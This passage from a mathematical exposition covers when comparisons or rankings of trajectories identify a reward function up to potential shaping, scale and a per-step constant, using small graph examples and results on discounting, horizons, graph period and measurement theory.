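The outsider can then detect a constant added to the reward of every arc that leaves a nonterminal state. At γ = 1/2, a constant k adds k to the return of an agent that moves to a terminal state immediately, but 2k to the return of an agent that never stops. The outsider can therefore learn from a person's comparisons between stopping and continuing whether an ordinary step has positive or negative value.

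### The three-state example at γ = 1/2

The three-state example has m − n = 1, so the comparisons fix a single number. To find it, choose one outgoing arc at each state. Only A offers a choice, so let the chosen arcs be A to B, B to A and C to B. Set each state's potential to the return from always following the chosen arcs:

$$\Phi(A)=1+\tfrac12\Phi(B),\qquad \Phi(B)=2+\tfrac12\Phi(A),\qquad \Phi(C)=0+\tfrac12\Phi(B).$$

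The solution is Φ(A) = 8/3, Φ(B) = 10/3 and Φ(C) = 5/3. Shaping with this potential makes the chosen arcs zero.

| Arc | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 5/3 − 8/3 = −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 2 | 4/3 − 10/3 = −2 | 0 |
| A to C | 4 | 5/6 − 8/3 = −11/6 | 13/6 |
| C to B | 0 | 5/3 − 5/3 = 0 | 0 |

Going to C once and then following the chosen arcs returns 29/6, while following the chosen arcs from the beginning returns 16/6. The remaining 13/6 is the difference between these returns, which is called the advantage of going to C in reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping leaves advantages unchanged and that the advantages relative to any one policy determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. In a deterministic process, they determine it up to shaping alone.

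The same method works on any finite graph in which every state has an outgoing arc. If we choose one arc per state, shaping can reduce the rewards on all n chosen arcs to zero, but it cannot change the advantages on the other m − n arcs. The chosen arcs play the same role as the n − 1 arcs of a spanning tree did for cycle sums. Two rewards differ by shaping exactly when their advantages, computed for the same chosen arcs, agree.

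If the reward's scale is also unknown, only the sign of 13/6 can be identified. Under the new reward, the return from A is 13/6 times the total discounted weight of the steps from A to C. A reward of 1 for the step from A to C and 0 for every other step therefore ranks all infinite trajectories from A as the original reward does. The rewards on this graph fall into three classes: those that favour going to C, those that favour going to B, and those that make all trajectories from A tie.

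When the reward for moving from A to C increased from 4 to 5, it broke a tie in the undiscounted ranking. At γ = 1/2, the same increase raises the advantage from 13/6 to 19/6 but leaves the ranking of infinite trajectories unchanged, as a change of scale would. Lowering the reward to 11/6 would make all trajectories tie, and lowering it further would reverse their original order.

The advantage depends on the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, it tends to 6 − 3 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is the long loop's reward over three steps minus three times the short loop's average reward per step. Data from agents with different discount factors can therefore reveal more about the reward, and Cao and colleagues show that such data can determine it up to a constant.

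### Other forms of discounting

The proof relies on exponential discounting, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor. Much evidence from the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward at time t the weight 1/(1 + ht), where h sets how quickly the weight falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership with reward −1, followed by exercise with reward −16 and a later benefit of 30. At h = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home for 0. After buying the membership, the agent values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. The value of a continuation therefore depends on when the agent evaluates it, and the step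 in the proof that factors out $\gamma^T$ fails.

Ordinary shaping fails for the same reason. Suppose we add 1 to every arc into a state and subtract 2 from every arc out of it. With h = 1, these changes cancel for an agent one step before the state, because 1 − 2/2 = 0. For an agent two steps before it, they add up to 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

Skalse and Abate study the choices of such agents rather than comparisons of trajectories, and they assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, since hyperbolic returns can otherwise be infinite. They distinguish naïve agents, who plan as if their preferences will not change, from sophisticated agents, who anticipate the change. If either kind chooses with Boltzmann noise, its behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of shaping. This shaping depends on the transitions and has no simple formula, but one can compute it by working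 backwards from the end of the episode. In almost any such environment, unless the agent's weight on the next step equals γ, some other reward produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, so someone who optimises the inferred reward that way may get the wrong policy.

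## Fixed horizons and the period of the graph

Shaping does not affect comparisons of infinite discounted trajectories because its end term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, tends to zero. If every trajectory stops after T steps, the end term remains and can differ between trajectories that stop in different states. Shaping can therefore change these comparisons, and on many graphs they leave only the per-step constant undetermined.

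Suppose that all trajectories start in the same state, have T steps and may end in any state. The graph is connected and has at least two states, every state has an outgoing arc, and the reward on an arc does not change with time. The outsider knows the differences between the trajectories' returns, for instance from the choices of a maximum-entropy demonstrator.

Shaping changes each return by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The trajectories share a start state, so this change leaves comparisons between their returns unchanged exactly when Φ has the same value at every state the agent can reach in exactly T steps. In the three-state example, these states depend on T as follows.

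| Steps from A | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B, C |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 or more | A, B, C |

With γ = 1 and two-step trajectories, the outsider cannot detect a potential of 1 at C and 0 at A and B. This potential raises the reward from A to C by 1 and lowers the reward from C to B by 1. With three or more steps, the outsider can detect every potential except a constant one, which changes no reward at γ = 1 and amounts to the per-step constant when γ is below 1.

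By the same reasoning, the comparisons on any graph can determine the reward up to the per-step constant only if the agent can be in any state after exactly T steps. If the agent cannot be in some state x after exactly T steps, let Φ(x) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. This shaping does not change the result of any comparison, but it does not change every reward by the same amount.

The condition is not sufficient. Three-step trajectories from A satisfy it, but each collects the reward from B to A exactly once, so comparing them cannot determine that reward. Every four-step trajectory from A leaves A exactly twice, so comparing these trajectories cannot detect a bonus of 1 on both arcs out of A. Five steps are enough, as the arc counts show.

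| Trajectory | A to B | B to A | A to C | C to B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A-B-A-B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A-B-A-B-A-C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A-B-A-C-B-A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| A-C-B-A-C-B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The only other five-step trajectory, A-C-B-A-B-A, has the same counts as A-B-A-C-B-A. Let x be the reward from A to B. Replacing one use of that arc with A to C raises the return from 7 to 10, so A to C has reward x + 3. Replacing another use of it with C to B lowers the return from 10 to 9, so C to B has reward x − 1. The last two rows then give B to A a reward of x + 1. The true rewards have x = 1. The rewards 0, 3, 0 and 3 have the same cycle sums but would give returns of 6, 6, 9 and 9, so these comparisons rule them out.

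### How long the trajectories must be

The following argument gives a sufficient length for any graph. Let T₀ be a number of steps after which the agent can be in any state. The same is true at every later step, because each state has an incoming arc from a state that was possible one step earlier. Suppose T is at least 2T₀ + 1 and a change D has the same total along every trajectory.

The agent can be back at the start with either T₀ or T₀ + 1 steps left. Trajectories that share a route back to the start differ only in what follows, so all walks of T₀ steps from the start have the same total of D. All walks of T₀ + 1 steps also share a total, though the two totals may differ. Each longer walk is a walk of T₀ steps plus a final arc, so the final arc always contributes the same amount. The agent can be in any state after T₀ steps, so the final arc can be any arc in the graph. Hence D is a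 per-step constant, the same on every arc. The argument also holds with discounting, because the final arc always has the same weight.

In the three-state example, T₀ = 3, so the argument guarantees success for seven or more steps. Counting arcs shows that five and six steps also work.

Kim and colleagues published the first theorem of this kind. In their graph of state-action pairs, an edge leads from one pair to another if the agent can take the second immediately after the first. The k-th layer of a vertex is the set of vertices the agent can reach from it in exactly k steps. A graph is "coverable" if, for some starting vertex and some number of steps T₀, the T₀-th layer of that vertex contains every vertex in the graph.

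Their Theorem 2 assumes that the graph is strongly connected and that behaviour determines the reward up to trajectory equivalence, as it does for a maximum-entropy demonstrator in a deterministic process with one start state. Any horizon of at least 2T₀ determines the reward up to the per-step constant if the graph is coverable at T₀, but no horizon does if the graph is not coverable. They number steps from 0 to T, so their horizon T means T + 1 arcs, and their bound has the same form as 2T₀ + 1.

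The numbers differ because a starting vertex in their graph fixes the first action. If the agent must begin with the arc from A to B, it needs five steps before it can take any of the four arcs next, so T₀ = 5 and the theorem requires 11 arcs. The rank of the path matrix gives the exact answer for each length. In the example, the rank first reaches m = 4 at five steps.

### Coverability and the period

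Kim and colleagues also prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic (Proposition 3). Suppose first that the graph is aperiodic. Then the agent can return to the start by closed walks whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. By repeating and combining these walks, it can return after any sufficiently large number of steps. It can therefore time its last return so that it reaches any chosen state at exactly the required step.

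Conversely, if the agent can be in any state after T₀ steps, it can also be in any state after T₀ + 1. It can then return to the start in either number of steps. Two consecutive integers have no common factor greater than 1, so the period is 1.

Aperiodicity is a weak requirement, since a single self-loop is enough to guarantee it in a strongly connected graph. Kim and colleagues expect many physical environments to have a self-loop, because an object at rest stays at rest if the agent applies no force. They imagine a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze with cheese, scents and traps, and they advise designing the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

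For strongly connected graphs, they test identifiability with an algorithm that Denardo published in 1977 for finding the period. It works much like the test for shaping. A search from a root assigns each state a level, which is its number of steps from the root along the search tree. For each arc from s to s′, we calculate

$$\text{level}(s)+1-\text{level}(s').$$

The period is the greatest common divisor of these numbers. The levels cancel around any cycle, so the numbers add up to the cycle's length, and their greatest common divisor divides every cycle length. Each number is also the difference between the lengths of two routes from the root to s′. Extending both routes by the same path back to the root gives two closed walks whose lengths have the same difference. The period divides both lengths, so it divides each number.

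In the three-state example, A has level 0 and both B and C have level 1. The arcs out of A give 0, the arc from B to A gives 2, and the arc from C to B gives 1, so the period is 1. Without the arc from A to B, the levels of A, C and B are 0, 1 and 2. The arc from B to A then gives 3 and the other arcs give 0, so the period is 3.

The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of arcs. Kim and colleagues run it on their graph of state-action pairs, but the transition graph has the same cycle lengths and usually fewer arcs. If each of 10 states has one arc to every other state, the transition graph has 90 arcs and the state-action graph has 810.

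Their second test does not require strong connectivity. It starts from an m × m matrix whose entry for two state-action pairs is nonzero if the second can follow the first. In the k-th power of this matrix, an entry is nonzero if the agent can get from the first pair to the second in exactly k steps. A coverable graph needs at most m² steps, so the test computes the m²-th power and checks the rows for the start. If any of these rows has no zeros, the graph is coverable. With repeated squaring, the test takes time proportional to m³ log m and memory proportional to m². For the three-state example, computing the 16th power takes four squarings.

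### Counting visits to states

Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to random transitions and to tasks with a known terminal reward, which the agent receives for the state where it stops. They say that a process has "full access" at horizon T if the agent can be in any state after T − 1 steps, when it takes its last action. In Theorem 3, they prove that the reward can be determined up to the per-step constant only if the process has full access at some horizon, possibly longer than the one observed.

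Their proof shows how identification can fail even if the agent can reach every state. If the agent can never return to the start, it leaves the start only once, at step 0, so the outsider cannot detect a constant added to the reward of every arc out of the start. If the agent can return only after a number of steps that is a multiple of some integer greater than 1, the states fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation, and the outsider cannot detect a shift of reward between successive groups.

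Full access reduces the problem from m unknown numbers to n. If the agent can be in state s just before the last step, then for any two arcs out of s there are two trajectories that differ only in which of those arcs they take last. An undetected change D must therefore have the same value, v(s), on every arc out of s. It remains to determine whether v can vary between states.

Each trajectory gives one row of a matrix with n columns. The row's entries count how often the agent acts in each state, with discount weights if γ is below 1. Cao and colleagues say the process has "full action-rank" if this matrix has rank n. All rows have the same sum, so a constant v gives every trajectory the same total. No other v does so if the rank is n, but if the rank is lower, some nonconstant v has a total of zero on every trajectory. Their Theorem 4 states that, under full access, the reward is determined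 up to a constant exactly when the process has full action-rank.

The terminal reward must be known. If the person attached an unknown value to each final state, shaping could change the rewards on the arcs, and lowering the value of each final state s by Φ(s) would cancel the end term. The comparisons would then leave all shaping undetermined again.

Corollary 1 gives a length that is long enough in a deterministic process. Let d be the largest number of steps that the agent needs to reach any state from the start by a shortest path. Let R and R′ be the lengths of two cycles through the start, with no common factor. It is enough that

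$$T\ge d+RR'.$$

The proof uses the fact that every whole number from RR′ upwards is a sum of copies of R and R′. The agent can go round the two cycles, choosing the number of laps so that all trajectories have the same length, and then follow a shortest path to any state. Paths to different states give different counts, and a second way of dividing the time between the two cycles gives the last independent row. If the start state has a self-loop, T ≥ d + 1 is enough.

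Cao and colleagues work through the three-state graph, starting from A. The agent can reach either of the other states in one step, so d = 1, and the cycles have lengths 2 and 3. The bound is therefore 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The table shows four of the trajectories, with the state in which the agent takes each of its seven actions.

| States where the agent acts | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
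|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B-A-C-B-A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A-B-A-C-B-A-B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A-B-A-C-B-A-C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A-B-A-B-A-B-A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Two of the four rows are identical, but the rows still have rank 3. If v has the same total on all four, then 3v(A) + 2v(B) + 2v(C) equals 3v(A) + 3v(B) + v(C), which gives v(B) = v(C). Setting either total equal to 4v(A) + 3v(B) then gives v(A) = v(B). So v is constant, and the comparisons determine the reward up to the per-step constant.

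The same bounds hold with random transitions if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Linear combinations of these actions can then reproduce deterministic moves in the equations.

### What remains when the graph has a period

In a strongly connected graph with period p, the states fall into p classes that the agent visits in a fixed rotation. After T steps from a given start, the agent is in the same class whichever actions it takes, and for large enough T it can be in any state of that class.

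Without discounting, the per-step constant and shaping whose potential is constant on this final class are both undetectable. For large T, nothing else is. To prove this, suppose that D has the same total along every trajectory of T steps, and take two cycles of lengths L₁ and L₂. Because the graph is strongly connected, some trajectory visits both. If T is large enough, the agent has time for either L₂ extra laps of the first cycle or L₁ extra laps of the second. Both detours take L₁L₂ steps, and the rest of the trajectory can be the same. The totals must agree, so

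$$L_2\,D(C_1)=L_1\,D(C_2),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{D(C_1)}{L_1}=\frac{D(C_2)}{L_2}.$$

D therefore has the same average, k, on every cycle, so, as with long-run averages, D is a constant k per step plus shaping. The constant adds kT to every return, so the end term Φ(s_T) must also be the same for every trajectory. Hence Φ is constant on the final class.

If that class contains q states, these potentials contribute n − q dimensions of change, and the per-step constant adds one more. The remaining freedom is

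$$n-q+1.$$

In an aperiodic graph q = n, and only the per-step constant remains.

A graph with two states, X and Y, provides a small check of the formula. Two parallel arcs lead from X to Y with rewards 5 and 2, and one arc leads back with reward 1. The period is 2, and each class contains one state, so the formula gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 dimensions. Starting from X, every four-step trajectory crosses to Y twice and goes back twice. The possible returns are 12, 9 and 6, which show only that one of the parallel arcs is worth 3 more than the other. Five-step trajectories show the same thing. Changing the reward on the arc back to X from 1 to 100 would not affect the differences between returns, because every trajectory of a given length collects that reward equally often.

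Adding a self-loop with reward 0 at X makes the graph aperiodic. Because the start has a self-loop and d = 1, two steps are enough.

| Two-step trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| X-X-X | 0 |
| X-X-Y by the first arc | 5 |
| X-X-Y by the second arc | 2 |
| X-Y-X by the first arc | 6 |
| X-Y-X by the second arc | 3 |

X-X-Y returns 5 more than X-X-X by the first parallel arc and 2 more by the second, so the rewards on those arcs are 5 and 2 higher than the reward on the self-loop. With the first arc used in both paths, X-Y-X returns 1 more than X-X-Y, so the reward on the arc from Y back to X is 1 higher than the reward on the self-loop. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains undetermined. Raising the reward on the arc back to X to 100 would now raise the return of X-Y-X from 6 to 105 and leave that of X-X-Y at 5.

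Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) found that a self-loop had the same effect in a larger experiment in *Learning True Objectives*. Their agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5-by-5 grid for 15 steps. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves at random to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. From any single starting square, the demonstrator's behaviour determined the reward up to a constant, but it no longer did when they prevented the agent from staying put. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every remaining move changes the colour of the agent's square, so the period is 2.

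The formula shows how much is lost in a deterministic version of this grid without self-loops. This version has 80 arcs, 13 squares of the corner colour and 12 of the other. For long trajectories, the remaining freedom has 13 dimensions if the trajectories end on the corner colour and 14 if they end on the other.

If a person separately compares trajectories of T steps and trajectories of T + 1 steps, the potential must be constant on each colour. Only two dimensions then remain, the per-step constant and the difference between the potentials of the two colours. Comparisons at more horizons cannot remove that difference. Cao and colleagues use this shift to prove Theorem 3, adding c to the rewards in one class and subtracting c/γ from the rewards in the next.

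### Graphs that are not strongly connected

The argument for 2T₀ + 1 steps does not use strong connectivity. In the graph with self-loops of reward 1 at P and 3 at Q, and parallel arcs of reward 10 and 0 from P to Q, the agent cannot go back from Q to P, but it can be in either state after one or more steps from P. Two-step trajectories already determine the reward up to the per-step constant. P-P-P has return 2, P-P-Q has return 11 or 1, and P-Q-Q has return 13 or 3. Therefore, one parallel arc is worth 9 more than P's self-loop, the other is worth 1 less, and Q's self-loop is worth 2 more. Cycle sums and infinite discounted comparisons each determined less of this reward.

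Kim and colleagues prove that coverability is still sufficient on such graphs but note that it is no longer necessary, and they leave the exact condition open. The results of Cao and colleagues give this condition for a deterministic process with one start state. Some horizon determines the reward up to the per-step constant if and only if the agent can reach every state from the start and the strongly connected component containing the start is aperiodic.

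Corollary 1 shows that these two conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary, because the agent must be able to reach any state in exactly T steps, and therefore in exactly T + 1 steps too. It can then return to the start in either T or T + 1 steps, which is impossible if the start's component has a period greater than 1. One search from the start and one run of the period algorithm on the start's component check both conditions in time proportional to n + m, much faster than the matrix-power test.

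Coverability is therefore necessary when there is one start state, but not always when there are several. Suppose two start states each have a self-loop and an arc to a third state, W, which has only a self-loop. Neither start state can reach the other, so neither covers the graph. But comparing the two-step trajectories from each start state determines the rewards on its self-loop and its arc to W, relative to the reward on W's self-loop. Together, these comparisons determine all five rewards up to one constant.

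For a given horizon T, Shehab and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient test that also covers random transitions and several starting states. The test assigns an unknown potential to every state at every time. In a deterministic process, a change D to the reward is undetectable exactly when some choice of these potentials, all zero at time T, makes the time-dependent shaping term equal D on every arc at every time the agent can take that arc. These conditions are linear equations, so the undetectable changes form a vector space, and the reward is determined up to the per-step constant exactly when that space is one-dimensional.

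The number of equations grows in proportion to T, whereas the number of trajectories can grow exponentially. On the 5-by-5 grid, four actions and 15 steps allow more than a billion action sequences, but the linear system has at most 475 unknowns and 1,500 equations. The test gives an exact answer for any graph, though it does not describe the graphs that pass in terms of their cycles or connections.

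Another of their grids has a wall that forces an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left side before going anywhere else. The agent cannot return to its start, and the test shows that the rewards along the wall could change arbitrarily without affecting behaviour. Prior knowledge about the reward can remove this ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to a burger restaurant and a charging station, the outsider only needs to find two weights. Behaviour then determined the reward exactly in three of the four placements they tried, and up to a constant in the fourth.

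### Why other results leave all shaping undetermined

Skalse and colleagues proved that infinite discounted trajectories leave all shaping undetermined. This is because shaping has less effect on the difference between returns as T grows. If the potentials of two possible end states differ by 1, shaping changes the difference between the returns by $\gamma^T$. At γ = 0.9 and T = 50, that is about 0.005. An outsider with exact data could still detect it, but small errors in the data would hide it. Without discounting, the effect stays at 1 however long the trajectories are.

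Other results leave shaping undetermined at a finite horizon because they let the reward vary with time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour then determines the reward only up to changes on state-action pairs that the demonstrator never visits and time-dependent shaping, where the potential is zero at the final time and free at all earlier times (Theorem B.2).

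In the three-state example with T = 7, a reward that can vary with time consists of 23 numbers, one for each arc the agent can take at each step. There are 17 free potentials, one for each state the agent can occupy at each step from 0 to 6. Behaviour therefore determines 23 − 17 = 6 numbers, one for each step at which the agent can be at A and has a choice.

If the reward cannot vary with time, it consists of only four numbers, and the same behaviour determines three of them. The extra information comes from assuming that the reward is fixed over time. A change that leaves the behaviour the same must still be time-dependent shaping, but it must also add the same amount to a given arc at every step. On an aperiodic graph with sufficiently long trajectories, only adding a constant k to every arc meets both requirements. Without discounting, this corresponds to a potential of −k(T − t) at time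 t, which is the same in every state and rises by k at each step until it reaches zero.

Assuming a constant reward therefore requires evidence. A person's preferences may change during a long task, and some behaviour is incompatible with every constant reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes a compromise, the reward that changes as few times as possible. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows before starting another. It finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

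The argument for constant rewards applies to each period in turn, starting with the last, if the times of the changes are known, the agent can be in any state at each change, and each period is long enough. The outsider can then determine the reward in each period up to a per-step constant specific to that period. If the times are unknown, the algorithm places each change as early as the data permit, so the person's preferences may have changed later than the algorithm's estimate.

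## When a ranking fixes the reward up to scale

In most of the results so far, the outsider knew the differences between returns. A person who ranks trajectories without error reveals only their order. If someone ranks three unrelated outcomes, such as holidays, any three numbers in the right order fit the ranking. But trajectories share arcs, so each reward contributes to many returns, and enough comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of these differences. Whether they do depends on how often the agent can repeat an arc and how heavily later rewards are discounted.

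### Repeating a cycle

In a strongly connected graph without discounting, a person's ranking of all closed walks at one state s determines the reward up to potential shaping and a positive factor. A closed walk at s is a trajectory of any length that starts and ends at s.

The proof compares repetitions. If W is a closed walk at s, then going round it p times is also a closed walk at s, with p times the return. Comparing W with two rounds of W shows whether its return r(W) is positive, negative or zero. For two closed walks V and W with positive returns, p rounds of V rank above q rounds of W exactly when

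$$\frac{r(V)}{r(W)}>\frac{q}{p}.$$

The ranking therefore determines which side of each fraction q/p the ratio lies on, and only one number satisfies all of these conditions. If both returns are negative, the inequality is reversed and the argument is the same. If V and W have returns of opposite sign, we add rounds of W to V until the combined walk's return has the same sign as W's. With k added rounds, the ratio of the combined walk's return to W's is r(V)/r(W) + k. The ranking fixes this sum, and therefore also r(V)/r(W).

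Let r′ be another reward with the same ranking. If some closed walk at s has a nonzero return under r, there is a positive λ such that r′(W) = λr(W) for every closed walk W at s. If all the returns are zero under r, they are also zero under r′, and the equation holds for any λ.

A cycle C that does not pass through s has the same property. The agent can travel from s to C and back, with or without a lap of C on the way. Both trips are closed walks at s, and their returns differ by the cycle sum of C. So r′ has the same cycle sums as λr, and by the cycle theorem the two differ only by shaping.

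In the three-state example, one round of the long loop ties with two rounds of the short one, so the ratio of the cycle sums is 2. If the reward from A to C rises to 5, the long loop's sum becomes 7, and three rounds of it tie with seven rounds of the short loop. When the ratio is irrational, no tie occurs, but the fractions still approach it from both sides.

Telling close reward values apart can require long trajectories. Suppose the outsider knows that the short loop is worth 3 and wants to know whether the long loop is worth 6.01 or 6.02. A comparison needs at least 150 rounds of the long loop to separate these values. At 150 rounds, the long loop returns either 901.5 or 903, while 301 rounds of the short loop return 903. The person would have to tell a tie from a gap of 1.5 in trajectories of hundreds of steps.

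### Comparing only equal lengths

If the person compares closed walks only with others of the same length, the comparisons again can't reveal the per-step constant, because it adds the same amount to both returns. The comparisons then determine the reward up to shaping, a positive factor, and the per-step constant.

To see why nothing else remains, take three closed walks U, V and W at s, and suppose that U's average reward per step lies between those of V and W. The agent can mix rounds of V and W so that V takes up any chosen fraction of the steps, and match the total length with rounds of U. Comparing the two shows whether U's average is above or below the mixture's. By varying the fraction, the outsider can find exactly where U's average lies between the other two. The mixture has the same role here as a gamble had for preferences over lotteries.

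The ranking therefore fixes all the averages up to a positive factor λ and an added constant k, so r′(W) = λr(W) + k·length(W) for every trip W. The formula extends to a distant cycle because the cycle's total reward is the difference between the totals of a trip that includes a lap of it and the same trip without the lap. The reward r′ − λr − k then sums to zero around every cycle, so it is shaping.

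In the three-state example, equal-length comparisons at A therefore show only that the long loop has the higher average. Shaping, the per-step constant and scale account for all four dimensions of the reward.

### The same method for measuring rods

People can measure length without a ruler by laying copies of one rod end to end next to copies of another. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in *Foundations of Measurement*, use the term "standard sequence" for the series of one copy, two copies, three copies and so on. If three copies of one rod reach as far as seven copies of another, the first rod is 7/3 times as long as the second.

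Repeating a closed walk forms a standard sequence in the same way. Joining two closed walks at s produces another closed walk whose return is the sum of their returns, just as lengths add. Unlike lengths, returns can be negative, so the proof includes an extra step for returns of opposite signs.

Luce and Suppes write in *Representational Measurement Theory* that such measurement aims to recode observations into numbers "in some reasonably unique fashion". Physical length is unique once someone chooses a unit, and so is the return of closed walks when the ranking compares walks of any length. If it compares only walks of equal length, the zero point is also free, as it is for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to the reward at every step moves it.

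The analogy fails under discounting because the copies of a loop no longer count equally. If the loop has length $L$, the second copy counts only $\gamma^L$ times as much as the first.

### Finitely many trajectories

A person can rank only finitely many trajectories, and such a ranking often leaves a range of possible rewards. One example is a single state with three self-loops worth 0, x and 1, where x lies strictly between 0 and 1. The person ranks all N-step trajectories by total reward, without discounting. The graph is strongly connected and aperiodic, and shaping leaves the rewards of self-loops unchanged.

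If the outsider knew the differences between returns, one-step trajectories would determine all three rewards up to the per-step constant. If the outsider knows only the order of the returns, one-step trajectories show that the middle loop's reward lies between the other two, but not where. Adding a constant and rescaling can always set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, which leaves the middle reward, x, unknown.

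Longer trajectories narrow the possible values of x. A trajectory that takes i steps round the middle loop and N − i steps round the loop worth 0 returns ix. One that takes j steps round the loop worth 1 and the rest round the loop worth 0 returns j. Comparing the two shows whether x is below, equal to or above j/i. Every other comparison reduces to one of this kind once the shared steps are cancelled, so the ranking determines only where x lies among the fractions with denominators up to N.

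For x = 0.3, the ranking gives the following.

| Steps | What the ranking shows about x |
|---|---|
| 2 | between 0 and 1/2 |
| 3 | between 0 and 1/3 |
| 4 to 6 | between 1/4 and 1/3 |
| 7 to 9 | between 2/7 and 1/3 |
| 10 | exactly 3/10 |

At ten steps, using the middle loop every time ties with three steps round the best loop and seven round the worst. An irrational x never produces such a tie, so no finite horizon determines it exactly, but the interval still shrinks. Neighbouring fractions in such a list, with denominators b and d, differ by 1/(bd), and b + d is greater than N, so the interval is at most 1/N wide.

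This matters for tests that use only the order of trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues also ignores positive rescaling, which is sensible for checking a ranking. But if the person values the middle loop at 0.3 and the test compares only two-step trajectories, a proposed reward of 0.45 for that loop gets a perfect score.

On any graph, whether a finite ranking fixes the reward up to scale depends on its ties. Let R be the rank of all the comparison vectors, and let R₀ be the rank of those that come from tied pairs. Any reward with the same ranking must preserve the ties, so it must satisfy R₀ independent equations. It must also preserve the strict preferences, but because there are finitely many trajectories, any small enough change to the reward does so. The rewards with the same ranking therefore form a region of dimension m − R₀.

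Someone who knew the return differences up to scale would be left with m − R + 1 dimensions. Unless all trajectories tie, the order is as informative as this exactly when

$$R_0=R-1.$$

In the three-loop graph, R = 2 for every N. At ten steps and x = 0.3, the ties have rank R₀ = 1, which is enough to identify the reward up to scale. At nine steps, the only ties are between trajectories that use the same loops in a different order. Their comparison vectors are zero, so R₀ = 0. If a reward produces no ties with nonzero comparison vectors, a finite ranking cannot identify it up to scale unless R is at most 1.

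*Uniqueness in Finite Measurement* (1989) surveys the same kind of problem in measurement theory, namely when an order on a finite set has an essentially unique numerical representation. Its cases include lengths and subjective probability, and they too lead to sequences with unusual number-theoretic properties.

### Potentials at different ends

A longer horizon does not always help the outsider. An agent can repeat a cycle as often as the horizon allows, but the end state's potential enters the return only once, so repetition cannot magnify it.

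In the three-state example without discounting, the return differences between five-step trajectories from A left only the per-step constant undetermined, but the order of those trajectories leaves more undetermined. For example, shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 1 changes the rewards from 1, 2, 4 and 0 to 2, 1, 5 and 0.

| Trajectory | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-A-B-A-B | 7 | 8 |
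| A-B-A-C-B-A | 9 | 9 |
| A-B-A-B-A-C | 10 | 11 |
| A-C-B-A-C-B | 10 | 11 |

The differences have changed but the order has not, and this holds for trajectories of every length. Under the original reward, every trajectory from A back to A has a return that is a multiple of 3, because the cycle sums are 3 and 6. Every trajectory from A that ends at B or C has a return one more than a multiple of 3. Raising the potential of B and C by δ raises the returns of trajectories ending there by δ, and for any δ between −1 and 2 they stay between the same two multiples of 3. So no comparison of trajectories from A changes, even if the person may compare trajectories of different lengths.

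If the ratio of the two cycle sums were irrational, comparisons of all lengths would determine δ exactly. The differences between closed walks would come arbitrarily close to every number, so the outsider could use them to bound the value of any ending as tightly as needed. With whole-number rewards, ties make the ratio easy to find, but the differences are regularly spaced, and a potential can change within the gaps between them without affecting any comparison.

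### Infinite trajectories with heavy discounting

If the agent in the three-loop graph continues forever, with γ below 1, shaping is the same as adding a constant to the reward at each step. So x is again the only unknown.

At γ = 0.2, every x between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same ranking of infinite trajectories. To derive this, take two different trajectories and look at the step where they first differ. Their rewards at that step differ by at least the smaller of x and 1 − x. Measured from that step, the later rewards can make up at most

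$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=0.25.$$

If x and 1 − x are both greater than 0.25, nothing that happens later can compensate for the first difference. The ranking then works like alphabetical order, where the first differing letter determines which word comes first. Such a ranking depends only on the order of the letters, so changing x within this range does not change it.

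The range ends where ties appear. At x = 0.25, taking the middle loop once and then the loop worth 0 forever ties with taking the loop worth 0 once and then the loop worth 1 forever. At x = 0.75, taking the loop worth 1 once and then the loop worth 0 forever ties with taking the middle loop once and then the loop worth 1 forever.

The rewards in this range can lead to different best choices when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent can choose between the middle loop forever and a coin toss that gives it either the best or the worst loop forever. The middle loop is the better choice if x = 0.7 and the worse one if x = 0.3. Skalse and colleagues therefore warn that noiseless comparisons may not contain enough information to find the best policy in random environments.

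With γ at 0.5 or above, the ranking determines x exactly, because some trajectory using only the loops worth 0 and 1 has the same return as taking the middle loop forever, x/(1 − γ). To construct this trajectory step by step, let y be the return still needed, which starts between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If y is at least 1, the trajectory takes the loop worth 1, and the return needed from the next step onwards is (y − 1)/γ. Otherwise it takes the loop worth 0, and the return needed from the next step onwards is y/γ.

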